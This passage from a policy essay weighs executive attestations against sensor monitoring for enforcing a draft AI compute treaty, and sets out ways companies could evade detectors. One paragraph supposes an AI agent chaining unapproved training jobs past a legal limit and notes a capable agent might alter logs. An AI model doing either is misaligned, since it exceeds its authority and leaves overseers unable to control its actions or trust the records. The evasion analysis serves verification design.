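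The 188,000 idle hours are the difficult part. In every row of the speed table, they are enough to exceed the 10^23 limit on further training of an older model, though even in the last row they are too few to train a new model to the 10^24 limit. The head of training should have to explain what her teams were doing while the chips were supposedly idle, and the security chief should report whether anybody bypassed the scheduler.

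The electricity bill would not be enough to rule out hidden work, because at roughly a kilowatt per chip, 188,000 hidden chip-hours would add less than 1 percent to the quarter's total. The verifier would need power readings for each rack, or even each chip, at the times when the log shows no work.

Researchers have begun to test such measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A program that had learned only from these recordings then caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would need a much lower rate or some way to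 combine the alarms. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something the company hadn't declared, which could be a weather simulation.

Two other papers cover power readings at a larger scale. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive an upper limit on the hidden computation consistent with a given power record. The limit is much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), they look for the regular rhythm of training in a whole data center's power use, but their evidence comes from simulated data.

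*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a hash of everything entering or leaving a data center. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original data. The company keeps the data, and the verifier can later pick records at random and have a secure facility check them. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to 3 percent. The device could expose a company that moved a secretly trained model out of the data center, but it would not directly detect the training, and the company could leave the model where it was.

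The verifier should also check the 20.5 million chip-hours that the company says it can explain, because a dishonest company would probably report no gap and label the forbidden run as work for customers. A run of 281,000 chip-hours would be only 1.4 percent of that total, but a random sample of 300 chip-hours would include part of it about 98 percent of the time. Recognizing the false entry is harder and may mean repeating the work in a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

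### Agents, rented chips and small firms

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to improve an older coding model overnight. The agent runs 40 training jobs of 3 × 10^21 FLOP each, and each job builds on the last. No single job needs approval, but together they reach 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit for older models. Nobody ordered a violation, and in the morning the researcher may see only that the model has improved.

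The clause on automated work would make the company search for training jobs that agents started without approval. The signers would commit no crime if they found and listed the 40 jobs, but they might be reckless if they knew agents could start such jobs and never looked. The company could prevent most of the problem by tying every agent's account to a named employee, who would sign a sub-certification for the agent's actions. A capable agent might also change the logs, so the outside copy has to be kept where no agent can reach it.

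For rented chips, the verifier can compare the company's figures with the cloud provider's. *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes audits in which providers add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours they billed. If a company declares 2 million rented chip-hours and its providers billed 2.3 million, the missing 300,000 are enough for a forbidden run. This check fails if the company rents through a front, because the bill would be in the front's name. The words "through anyone else" in the attestation would at least make that arrangement a crime for the executive who knew about it.

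The attestation is probably most valuable for chips in countries outside the agreement. Inspectors have no right to enter a data center there, and the provider may refuse to answer questions. But the executive who rents it lives in a member state, where prosecutors have jurisdiction over her.

Small firms need a simpler attestation. At a company with five employees, the same person may run training, infrastructure and security, and five signatures from her would add nothing. But a complete exemption would be a mistake, because 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit for older models in 73 days. The draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster larger than that.

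A sensible dividing line would be about 130 H100s, the number that could just reach 10^24 FLOP in a quarter. Companies above it would use the full form. Companies with 16 to 130 chips could send one page, signed by the owner, that gives the number of chips and the size of the largest training run. Both forms should count training from earlier quarters, because otherwise a firm with 65 chips could spread a forbidden run over six months.

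### Trade secrets

Under the draft treaty, the international body must protect confidential information, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China. An American company's list of training runs would therefore reach the Chinese government. The company would reasonably object, because the size and timing of its runs could reveal its research plans.

The company could send only the signed page, the totals and a hash of each annex. The annexes would stay in a secure room on the company's premises, where inspectors could read them but not copy them. If someone later edited the entry for one cluster, the hash would no longer match. A matching hash would show only that the annex hadn't changed, so inspectors would still have to find out whether it was accurate.

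Some secrets would still be disclosed, because the draft treaty requires states to declare the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster. A verifier could hardly do its job without this information.

### The right against self-incrimination

An executive who approved a forbidden run would have to confess to sign truthfully. In the United States, she may keep silent, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give testimony that could convict them. But the amendment does not protect lies, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Brogan v. United States* (1998), so she may not sign a false statement.

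The harder question is whether the law could punish an employee for refusing to attest. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not convict a gambler for failing to register under a federal tax law. Nearly every state banned gambling, so registering would have amounted to a confession. But in *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and give their names. That law applied to all drivers, most of whom had committed no crime. An attestation law seems closer to the law in *Byers*, because training AI models is normally legal. However, stating whether a training run broke the limit is more incriminating than giving a name.

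A right to refuse avoids most of the self-incrimination problem, because nobody forces the executive to sign. She should not have to explain her refusal either, since the explanation might incriminate her. The duty to correct old attestations should fall on the company, which has no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the president of two companies had to hand over their records even if the contents might incriminate him. The verifier could therefore still get the chip logs without the executive's testimony.

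Chinese law forbids forced self-incrimination but also requires suspects to answer investigators truthfully, so the agreement itself would have to guarantee the right to refuse. A signer in China might not trust that guarantee if her government had ordered the run.

### What sensors can and cannot replace

Attestations would be cheap compared with technical monitoring. The main cost is keeping good records, which a company needs anyway to share its chips among its teams. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring from outside the chips might need a sensor or network tap for every data center AI chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would cost less but have a larger margin of error. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but installing it everywhere would cost far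 more.

Attestations could also start sooner than monitoring built into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that on-chip meters have no working prototypes, though it describes chip registries as feasible in the near term. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features in chips to take another two to five years to develop. A government could require attestations and inspections in the meantime.

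But a signed attestation is a poor substitute for a working sensor, which can raise an alarm during a run and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or fear of prison. If the verifier could reliably measure every chip, it would have little need for an executive's statement of how many hours the chips ran.

People would still need to vouch for the measurements that Kimpson's program relies on. The program learns what permitted work looks like from recordings made on the company's own chip, so a company could cheat by training a model during the recording. When Kimpson mixed about 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He recommends that the verifier witness the recordings. The head of infrastructure should also attest that nothing else ran on the chip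 during them, because an inspector beside a server cannot see what software it is running.

Sensors also measure only the chips they are attached to. If the company had rented a thousand chips abroad under another name, the sensors would miss them, but the chief executive, the finance chief or an engineer might know.
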